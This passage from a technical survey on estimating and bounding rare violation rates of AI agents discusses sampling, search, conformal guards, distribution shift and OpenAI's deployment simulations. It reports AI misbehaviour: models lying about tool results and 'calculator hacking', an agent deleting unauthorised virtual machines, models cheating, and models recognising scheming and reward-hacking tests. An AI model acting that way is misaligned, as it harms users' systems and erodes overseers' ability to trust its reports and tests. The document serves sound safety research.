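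No such method works for upper bounds. Suppose a tester draws *n* runs from any proposal, finds no violations, and claims that the rate is below *u*. For 95% confidence, the test must have at least a 95% chance of hitting any set of runs that would make the claim false if those runs were the violations. Consider the set that the proposal neglects most:

1. Sort all possible runs by Q(*y*)/P(*y*), the factor by which the proposal amplifies them.
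2. Starting with the least amplified, collect runs until their ordinary probabilities add up to *u*.
3. Amplification averages 1 over all ordinary runs, because the probabilities in Q add up to 1. Over the least amplified runs, it averages at most 1.
4. Each run from the proposal therefore hits this set with probability at most *u*, and all *n* runs miss it with probability at least (1 − *u*)^*n*.

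If the violations are exactly this set, the claim is safe only when (1 − *u*)^*n* is at most 5%. Plain sampling has the same condition, so without an assumption about where violations lie, no proposal can give a lower upper bound than plain sampling after a test that finds no violations. The tester in the example does worse than with plain sampling because half of the 10,000 runs took route A and gave no information about other routes. The upper bound therefore can't be lower than about 0.06%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 ordinary runs without a violation.

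A justified assumption about where violations can occur can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the rental firm's database lets the agent change only the bookings of the customer who wrote in. The agent then can't delete the wrong booking if the customer has only one, so every violation of this kind lies in the 1% of requests from customers with two or more. If 3,000 runs on such requests show no violation, the bound is 0.1% for those requests and 0.001% overall. Without the assumption, the same overall bound would take about 300,000 runs. The assumption is justified because the database enforces it, whereas a tester who assumes that deletions always begin with a stray token is only guessing.

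### Experiments on tokens and text

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simplest version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as English text or computer code, and estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare token. Their models were transformers with one, two and four layers. They checked their estimates against about four billion (2³²) inputs per distribution, which let them test probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, although a reference value that low is based on only about four occurrences. Importance sampling over inputs had lower average losses than methods that model the activations.

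Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested adaptive splitting on the same models and inputs. They split last-layer activations instead of texts, so the margin by which the target token beats or trails its strongest competitor serves as a natural score. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, but splitting did not. Splitting was also usually more accurate than the best earlier activation method when over- and underestimates were penalized equally. The earlier method did better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate.

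For a safety claim, overestimating the probability of a violation is more tolerable than underestimating it, but neither method guarantees against an underestimate. Splitting draws activations from a fitted distribution, some of which may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds.

Angell and colleagues studied complete answers rather than single tokens. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

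Their proposal adds a *steering vector* to the model's activations, computed from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless examples. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. This comparison covers probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴, because rarer answers seldom appear in 10,000 samples.

Some of their estimates are far smaller and have no such check. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 0.15%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the original request was exactly zero, but another rewording gave 14%. To estimate a rate for real use, a tester must therefore also sample many wordings. Angell and colleagues do this by using their estimates in an extrapolation across queries, similar to the one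 Jones and colleagues use.

A related method needs no weights. The tester blends the token scores of the original model with those of a less safe version, measures how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolates the trend to the original. With Qwen 3 4B, this approach needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to tell which requests the model would occasionally comply with. It assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate changes linearly as the blend shifts toward the original model. It can also miss route B if the less safe model never takes it, because blending in that model won't make the route more common.

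Yang and colleagues estimated the lowest probabilities for text of more than one token. They trained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, penalized it for departing from the original, and adjusted the penalty according to the observed weights. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most of the 319 events, a particular token appeared somewhere in a response of 10 to 50 tokens.

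They chose such events because the answers can be checked with little computation. Adding up the model's probability of writing the token next, at each step until it appears, gives an unbiased estimate even if the token never appears in the response. About a million ordinary responses were enough to measure a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within 1%. A tester could use the same calculation for a violation that consists of one exact command, but it would miss every other way of writing that command.

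For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the trained proposal took 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 25 days for plain sampling. The savings were much smaller for events that required three words, at most a factor of 35 if the words had to appear in order and 11 if they could appear in any order. For three-word events with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or more, training took more computation than it saved.

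| Experiment | Event | Lowest probability checked | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One next token, random inputs | 10⁻⁹ | No single factor |
| Parulekar and Liu | One next token, random inputs | 10⁻⁹ | No single factor |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful or misleading answer to a fixed question | About 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen words or profanity in up to 50 tokens | 10⁻⁹ | Median factor of 5,670 in computing, for single tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ |

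None of these experiments involved an agent with tools. Wang, Dong and colleagues also tested images or text, as did Liu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cite the deletion of a production database as a reason for their work. But an agent may write thousands of tokens before it deletes a database, and nobody has a reference probability to compare the estimate with. The results from Yang and colleagues show that a proposal distribution can work for probabilities of one in a billion when the target is known exactly and the responses are short.

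The number of tasks is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues train a new proposal for each event, which took between 4 and 45 minutes even for these small models. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 tasks would take more than 100 days on one processor. Angell and colleagues save this time by tuning one proposal on a tenth of their requests and using it for all of them, but a shared proposal is more likely to miss a route to a violation that exists only on some tasks.

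### Searching the agent's likely runs

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that testers should search an agent's possible runs instead of sampling them. They tested their search program, BOA, on agents that call tools. BOA treats the possible runs on one task as a tree that branches where the model could write different text, with the environment's responses linking one turn to the next. It extends the text four tokens at a time, first covering a variety of beginnings and then following the branches that a judge rates most dangerous.

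The search is limited to runs above a likelihood threshold. For a run of *n* tokens, the threshold is a chosen fraction ε of the average probability that the agent gives to the first *n* tokens of its own runs. The *safety score* is then

S = (total probability of safe runs above the threshold) / (total probability of all runs above the threshold)

A score of 1 means that every run above the threshold is safe. Runs below it count in neither total, and they can make up most of the agent's runs. Suppose an agent gives one standard refusal 10% of the time and otherwise writes one of a billion equally likely answers of the same length. The average probability is about 1%, almost entirely because of the refusal. With ε = 0.0001, the threshold is one in a million. Each of the other answers falls far below that, so the agent scores 1 even if all billion are harmful.

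The remedy is to report the denominator as well. If the runs above the threshold have a total probability of 99.9%, the violation rate on that task is at most the unsafe part of that total plus 0.1%. This bound is certain if the search is complete, the judge is right and the environment responds as modelled. A total this high may be achievable for short answers, especially if the agent samples only from the most likely tokens, as the tested models did. It is not achievable for long runs, for the same reason that the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues yields no useful upper bound.

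Lin and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 72 tasks from a safety benchmark. On tasks where every model's single most likely run was safe, the best model, Llama-3.1 70B, still had an average score of 0.88. The search therefore found unsafe runs that the usual test missed, taking two to six minutes per task on average. Developers can study and fix each of these failures.

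The reported scores are less exact than the definition. The search stopped after at most ten minutes per task, and the judge often had to rate short continuations instead of finished runs. The paper describes the measured score as the share of *explored* runs that the judge called safe, and a search that seeks out dangerous branches may overrepresent them. Malformed tool calls count as safe because they never reach the environment, although a real agent would often try again. The definition treats the environment's responses as fixed, which excludes a server that fails only occasionally. Lin and colleagues also chose the tasks partly by how the models had behaved on them, so the average score over all 72 doesn't estimate a violation rate in ordinary use.

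Search and sampling miss different violations. An agent might delete the wrong table in one run in 1,000 but word its reasoning differently each time. Each of those runs may be far too improbable for BOA to consider, but 3,000 ordinary runs would probably include about three of them. On a short task, BOA might easily find a violation that consists of one fixed sequence of commands with a probability of one in a million, but 3,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss it.

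## What a bound is worth when deployment differs from testing

Counting, calibration and importance sampling all give bounds for runs drawn from the test distribution. Any difference between that distribution and the distribution of runs in deployment is called a *distribution shift*. How far a bound from testing still applies after a shift depends on what changed and by how much.

### What can change

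A new mix of familiar tasks is the easiest change to handle. Suppose the rental firm introduces family accounts, and the share of requests from customers with two bookings rises from 1% to 5%. If the agent still picks the wrong booking in 10% of those cases, its violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A tester who recorded results separately for each kind of customer can calculate this without new runs. Rahman and colleagues do something similar for attacks on tool calls. Attacks reached 85% to 94% of the recipient and account fields in their benchmarks, so the same guard's violation rate would be about 90 times lower if attacks reached only 1% of them. They therefore also report the rate among attacked fields, which does not depend on how common attacks are.

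Often the assessor can't compute the new failure rate and only has grounds to believe that the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the case of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 0.01% of scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 0.1%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this only to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and more winter driving would add little.

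New tools or permissions are harder to handle because they allow actions that had probability zero in the test. If 2% of deployment runs use a new tool and the rest go as before, the old data give a bound of just over 2%, by the same rule as for situations that a simulator omits. Rahman and colleagues tested their guard on unfamiliar tools and on other models without recalibrating it. It stayed within budget in all eight shifted conditions, but they call this empirical compliance and reserve "certificate" for data exchangeable with the calibration set.

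When the developer updates the model, every action probability may change. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask what an old system's record implies about its replacement. If the old failure rate is known to be *p*, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new one is at most

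1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* = 0.01% and *c* = 99%, this is 1.01%. The 1% chance that the assessor is wrong contributes about 100 times as much to that figure as the old system's record does, because in that case nothing limits how bad the new system could be.

An assessor who is certain that a new model is no worse than the old one still cannot reuse their beliefs about the old one as a prior. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to have a violation rate of 0 or 1%. After 1,000 clean runs, its expected rate would be about 0.00004%, because an agent with a 1% rate would almost never pass. Now suppose the new version lowers the possible 1% rate to 0.1%. An agent with a 0.1% rate has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs, so the new version's expected rate after the same clean test is 0.027%, about 600 times higher than the old agent's.

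If an agent is tested on runs of 20 actions and then deployed on longer runs of the same tasks, the test still bounds the chance of a violation in the first 20 actions, but not in later ones. If the risk per action stayed constant, runs of 100 actions would have about five times the violation rate. But the risk per action may well grow, because instructions can lose influence during a run, as Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 did.

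Other agents in the environment can make a test of one agent almost irrelevant. Suppose one agent marks possible duplicate bookings for a person to check, and another deletes marked bookings at night. Each could pass a million test runs alone, yet together they would delete real bookings. The results from testing each agent alone remain informative only for runs in which the agents do not touch the same data. For all other runs, the firm has to test the agents together.

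### Correcting for a shift of known size

Let *p* and *q* be the violation rates under the test distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. Suppose the test gives a bound of 10⁻⁴ on *p*, and we can limit how far Q lies from P. Different ways of measuring that distance lead to very different corrections to the bound.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of runs. The runs that contain a violation are one such set, so

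*q* ≤ *p* + TV

*Relative entropy* is the average of ln(Q(*y*)/P(*y*)) over deployment runs *y*. Sorting the runs into only two groups, those with a violation and those without, cannot increase it. The relative entropy between the two groups is the quantity *h* from the Chernoff bound, so *q* is at most the largest rate for which

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ D

where D is the limit on the relative entropy. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the same reduction to two outcomes to make conformal thresholds hold for every deployment distribution within a given distance of the test distribution.

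The *density ratio* of a run is Q(*y*)/P(*y*), or how many times more common the run is in deployment than in testing. If it never exceeds *r*, adding up the probabilities of the violating runs gives

*q* ≤ *r* · *p*

| Limit on the shift | Deployment bound if the test bound is 0.01% | Deployment bound if the test bound is 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| Relative entropy at most 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16% |
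| Density ratio at most 5 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

A hundred times more testing lowers the last bound by a factor of 100, the relative entropy bound by a factor of 2.4, and the total variation bound by about 1%. None of the corrections is too cautious, because in each case some shift of the permitted size raises the rate to the corrected bound. The relative entropy bound also depends on the order of the distributions. It rises from 0.38% to 1.05% if the limit of 0.01 applies to an average over test runs instead of deployment runs.

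A small violation rate can multiply even when the distance is small, because these distances don't measure which runs change. A total variation distance of 0.01 means that about one run in 100 can be replaced by a different one. If all the replacements are violations, a rate of 10% rises to 11%, but a rate of 0.01% rises to 1.01%, about a hundred times higher. To be sure that the rate at most doubles, the tester needs a distance no larger than the rate.

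Limits on powers of the density ratio lie between these cases. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, prove bounds which imply that if the *k*th power of the ratio averages at most M over test runs, then

*q* ≤ M^(1/*k*) · *p*^(1 − 1/*k*)

With *k* = 2, 100 times as much testing lowers the bound by a factor of 10, and with *k* = 10 by a factor of 63. The bound falls in proportion to the amount of testing only if the extreme values of the ratio are limited.

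These are worst cases, and most changes probably do less damage. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study small changes to one parameter, which for an agent might be the sampling temperature. Let σ be the standard deviation, across runs, of the derivative of a run's log-probability with respect to the parameter. The textbook limit on the relative change in the rate *p*, per unit of the parameter, is σ√((1 − *p*)/*p*), or about 100σ at a rate of 0.01%. They regard this as useless for rare events and derive a sharper limit, which is about 4.3σ at the same rate if the derivative is normally distributed. But the sharper limit requires knowing the distribution of the derivative's extreme values, and it covers only gradual changes in a parameter, not the addition of a new tool.

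When updating a model, the developer can enforce a bound on the density ratio instead of assuming one. Prinster and colleagues enforce their cap on action probabilities by randomly rejecting some of the new model's proposed actions. If the environment responds as before, a cap of 5 on the density ratio for whole runs keeps the new violation rate within five times the old one. But if the increase is spread evenly over a run of 1,000 tokens, each token can become only 0.16% more likely, so the new model would have to behave almost exactly like the old one.

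### Why test data cannot show the size of the shift

A deployment may match the test exactly, or 1% of its runs may enter a situation that never occurs in testing and in which the agent always does harm. The test data are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only those data gives the same answer, and a bound of 0.01% is wrong in the second case. Larger tests do not help. The density ratio and the relative entropy are both infinite in the second case, and only total variation gives a finite correction.

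A sample of deployment inputs helps somewhat, even if nobody has checked those runs for violations. But as with the gaps in a simulator, the firm needs about 30,000 real runs to show that a new situation makes up less than 0.01% of deployment, and it could count violations directly in those runs. It also has to recognise the situation as new. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating total variation as impractical without access to both densities, and nobody can specify the density of customers' requests to an agent next month.

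Shifts can be large even when people try to avoid them. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers followed the original procedures to rebuild the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, and the error rates of published models rose by 50% to 100%. In *CRC-Screen* (2026), a study of screening DNA orders for hazards, leaving out one taxonomic family at a time produced total variation distances of 0.19 to 0.44. Adding distances like these to a violation rate would put every bound above 19%, even if testing found no violations.

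Opoku and Banahene state that no method can certify the same risk after drift without an assumption connecting the old distribution to the new one. They assume that the average risk changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the old and new runs, measured on a numerical summary of each run. They estimate L from how quickly failures change across the calibration runs. This is reasonable for gradual drift, but calibration runs cannot reveal a sudden rise in risk just outside the region they cover. Their formula also includes a Hoeffding margin, and reducing it to 0.01% would take about 150 million equally weighted runs.

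### Reweighting old results

If the density ratio is known, the tester can do better than multiply the bound by the ratio's maximum. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber et al., 2019) covers shifts in which the inputs change but the outcome for a given input keeps the same distribution. The method weights each calibration point in proportion to its density ratio and computes the conformal threshold from the weighted points. The guarantee then holds exactly for the new distribution if every input possible in deployment was also possible in testing.

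They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, described by five variables. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, as intended, but only 82% of the time after an artificial shift in two of the variables. Weighting raised coverage to 91%, both with the true weights and with weights estimated by a classifier. The classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and the odds it gives that an input is new are proportional to the density ratio.

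Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues compute as (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². This figure can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose a better version of the rental firm's agent completes 10,000 runs without a violation, and 100 of those runs involve customers with two bookings. If the share of such customers rises to 5% in deployment, their runs get a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.96. The effective sample size is about 8,600, for which the rule of three gives a bound of 0.035%. But if only customers with two bookings are at risk, only their 100 runs are relevant. The bound is then 3% for those customers and 0.15% overall, about the same as multiplying the original 0.03% bound by 5.

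Estimating the weights adds further error. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* extends its guarantee to shifts with a known density ratio, but its proof doesn't cover the error from estimating that ratio. One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the new distribution. This made the weight infinite, so they limited the classifier's probabilities to between 1% and 99%. That is sensible when the two distributions overlap, but for a situation that never occurred in testing, the infinite weight is correct and limiting it hides the lack of evidence. Their data had five variables, whereas an agent's input runs to thousands of tokens, so a classifier will give many more inputs a probability of 100%.

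*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a method that lets the firm keep adding calibration data and recalibrating. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every threshold set along the way is within budget. For a budget of 0.01% at 95% confidence, the agent can take no action until the firm has about 72,000 calibration points, compared with 30,000 for a single calibration at a fixed time. The method extends to deployment under a shift, but again only if the density ratio is known.

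### When nobody knows the density ratio

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how much conformal methods lose under an unknown shift. The *coverage* of a threshold is the probability that the next score stays within it. If the *i*th calibration point has a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, the loss of coverage is at most

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ)

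where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the data sequence and the same sequence with the new point and the *i*th point swapped. For independent points, this is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two points. Giving old data less weight therefore limits the damage from gradual drift. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

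Very small budgets leave little room for down-weighting older runs. If each run gets 0.99 times the weight of the run after it, the weights add up to at most 99, so the smallest budget the method can certify is 1%. Certifying 0.01% requires a factor of about 0.9999. With that factor, the loss from drift stays below 0.01% only if the distribution moves by at most five billionths per run in total variation.

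Comparing the distributions of the scores instead of the complete data improves the bound, because many changes in the data do not affect the score. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens it further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In its example, the total variation bound is meaningless while the new one still supports 90% coverage. The new bound could help with a guard that gives graded scores, but not with a plain count of violations, because the two distances are equal for a yes-or-no outcome.

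### Adjusting the guard after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method replaces the fixed budget α with a working budget αₜ and updates it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the method made an error at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005 in their experiments. For a guard, an error is a violation it let through. Each such violation lowers the working budget and makes the guard stricter, while each step without one makes the guard slightly more permissive. Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of errors converges to α for any sequence of data. In their tests on stock prices, a fixed threshold failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near its 90% target.

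For a guard, only an excess of violations matters. Once the working budget is negative, the guard blocks everything, so it can never fall below −γ. Adding up the updates then shows that the number of violations in T actions is at most

αT + α₁/γ + 1

With a budget of 0.01%, a starting value α₁ of 0.01% and a step size of 0.005, the guard can exceed the budget by about one violation, even if an adversary picks the actions. But a single violation pushes the working budget so far below zero that the guard blocks the next 9,800 actions. A step size of 0.00001 avoids this shutdown but allows up to 11 excess violations.

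This guarantee applies to the long-run average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one. It doesn't limit the risk of the next action. If an agent took ten million harmless actions and then committed 1,000 violations in a row, the average would still be within a budget of 0.01%. With a step size of 0.005, the working budget would have risen to about 5 during the harmless actions, and the guard would block nothing until about 800 violations had occurred. A developer can prevent most of this by capping the working budget near α, but the guard still tightens only after a violation has happened and somebody has noticed it.

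The method therefore suits harm that is frequent, reversible and quickly discovered, such as deleted calendar entries that users restore the same day. It is a poor fit for the deletion of a production volume with its backups, where the first error may be the only one that matters. Delayed discovery makes the method less effective even for reversible harm. If the firm audits its agent's actions once a week, the guard keeps its old threshold all week while violations accumulate.

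### Noticing that the rate has risen

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and watch for a change in the violation rate. Suppose testing and early use put the rate at 10⁻⁵ per run, and a shift raises it tenfold to 10⁻⁴. The first violation then comes after 10,000 runs on average, but it is weak evidence of a shift, because even at the old rate there is about a 10% chance of a violation in 10,000 runs.

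If the firm examines one block of 30,000 runs and raises an alarm at two or more violations, it has an 80% chance of detecting the tenfold rise and a 3.7% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To detect the rise with 95% probability while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%, it must examine about 63,000 runs and raise the alarm at three or more violations.

Continuous monitoring is usually more practical, since nobody knows when a shift will begin. One rule is to raise an alarm whenever two violations occur within 18,000 runs of each other. If the violation rate rises tenfold, the alarm comes after 22,000 runs on average. At the old rate, there is a false alarm about once every 700,000 runs. A developer with ten million runs a day would detect the rise in about three minutes if it could spot violations immediately. It would also get about 14 false alarms a day, so it would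 want a stricter rule. A rental firm with 200 runs a day would take almost four months to detect the rise.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge also flags 0.1% of harmless runs, a tenfold rise in violations raises the share of flagged runs only from 0.101% to 0.110%. Detecting that increase with the same error rates as the 63,000-run test takes about 1.4 million runs, unless people review the flags and remove the false alarms.

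Changes in the inputs can be much easier to detect than changes in the violation rate. If all the agent's violations involve customers with two bookings, and the share of such customers rises from 1% to 10%, the violation rate rises tenfold. The firm can detect the change in the share from about 60 requests, a thousand times fewer than it needs when counting violations, and probably before any harm occurs. But the firm has to know which share to watch, and an updated model can raise the violation rate even if customers' requests stay the same.

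## Whether test runs resemble deployment

The corrections in the previous section require a limit on how much deployment differs from testing, and test data alone cannot provide one. Past releases can provide some evidence if the developer predicted a rate before each release and then measured it in actual use. OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2026.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

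Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with one ChatGPT model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the next model reply to this *prefix*. A language model then grades each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false statements about what a tool returned. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real replies, so its errors affect the forecast and the observed rate in much the same way.

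The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, business customers and conversations with attached files, and it examined single chat replies rather than complete runs. Its results are therefore better evidence about the forecasting method than about side effects on files or databases.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven. The team made forecasts without knowing the outcome in only four of the 13 cases, all for GPT-5.4. The other nine are reconstructions of earlier releases.

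The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not influence the forecasts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts.

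| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

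Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as in the last period. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the study found no significant gain (*p* = 0.66). The simulation's large success on lying about tools and its large failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out. It came closer than last period's rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether it will.

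A confidence bound would not have shown how common calculator hacking was. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases in 200,000 replies, for which the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 3.9 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times higher. The bound accounts only for chance in the sample, which was not the source of the error.

One could instead use past forecasts as a calibration set, as in conformal prediction. The two largest underestimates among the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were by factors of 21 and 3.5. If a new behaviour were exchangeable with these 20, multiplying its forecast by 3.5 would give an upper bound on the real rate that holds with 90% probability, and multiplying by 21 would raise that probability to 95%. Exchangeability is doubtful here because all 20 forecasts came from one release and one version of the software, but a margin of this size still allows for error more realistically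 than the confidence interval alone.

OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour of a kind that nobody has thought of must be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search finds any new kind that appears at least ten times. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, a new kind would appear 20 times on average in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%. If there were ten such kinds, the probability that any of them appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%, by the union bound. The search found no new kinds, but there is little evidence that it would have found them. Calculator hacking was the only new kind in the whole period, and the team checked only afterwards that the search would have found it.

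### Errors from the environment and from changed traffic

After the release, the team could use GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and traffic matched real use, so any remaining difference came from the replay environment, meaning the software that runs the model and the tools it calls. To isolate the effect of changed traffic, the team compared replays of GPT-5.2's conversations with replays of GPT-5.4's in the same environment.

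The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the software that serves real users. They have since removed that difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same check for GPT-5.5. The replay's median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance.

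This is encouraging because engineers can repair an environment but cannot stop customers from changing their requests. However, the finding comes from successive chat models that people used in similar ways, and the researchers warn against applying it to a large jump in capability. Rates also varied during a single model's deployment, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the system prompt account for some of that variation.

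Repairing the simulation also makes earlier forecasts harder to check. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

### Agents that change what they touch

A chat reply changes little in the outside world, but a coding agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, databases and services. The most realistic test would connect the new model to the live systems. If the model then deleted a production database, the test would cause the harm it was meant to measure, much as Anthropic's exercises led to break-ins at real organisations. Testing on a copy of the systems avoids this harm, but nobody can copy every outside service as it was on the day of the original run.

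Williams and colleagues replaced the live systems with a *tool simulator*, a language model that writes the response each tool call would have received. The simulator can consult the original run, execute commands in a container that holds the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool calls and their responses, and read from network services without writing to them. They tested it on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, OpenAI described the rates of misaligned behaviour as just about within the error bars of the real ones.

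The simulation predicted that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the new model, it saw increases of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, picked three others without asking, stopped their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. The match between the predicted and observed increases is good evidence that simulation can predict a rise in side effects, although some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

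The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in that simulation at about 0.25% of coding tasks. OpenAI's September simulation, which used a longer list of misbehaviours, produced severe flags on 73 of 54,218 tasks (0.135%) for the same model and 34 (0.063%) for GPT-6 Astra. The 95% upper bound on Astra's rate is 0.083%, only a third higher than the observed rate, so uncertainty about the simulation probably matters more than chance variation in the number of flags.

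Even this simulator will miss some side effects, such as the PocketOS deletion, unless someone has already recorded a similar one, because read-only access cannot show what a write would do. The sample also includes only tasks whose files OpenAI could reconstruct, and runs that depend heavily on outside services are probably rarer in it than in real use.

A discriminator's failure to spot the simulation is also weak evidence that test runs resemble deployment, since a better discriminator might succeed. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs were judged to be the real ones in only 42.6% of comparisons. Even with a perfect discriminator, the measurement must be very precise when violations are rare. Showing that the total variation distance is at most 0.1% requires showing that the perfect discriminator is right at most 50.05% of the time, which takes about 2.7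 million comparisons.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

The agent also has access to anything that distinguishes a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and test runs and asked it which were evaluations. They separately measured how often the model's reasoning during a run mentioned an alignment test, which checks for misbehaviour rather than ability.

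| GPT-5.2 | Classed as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |

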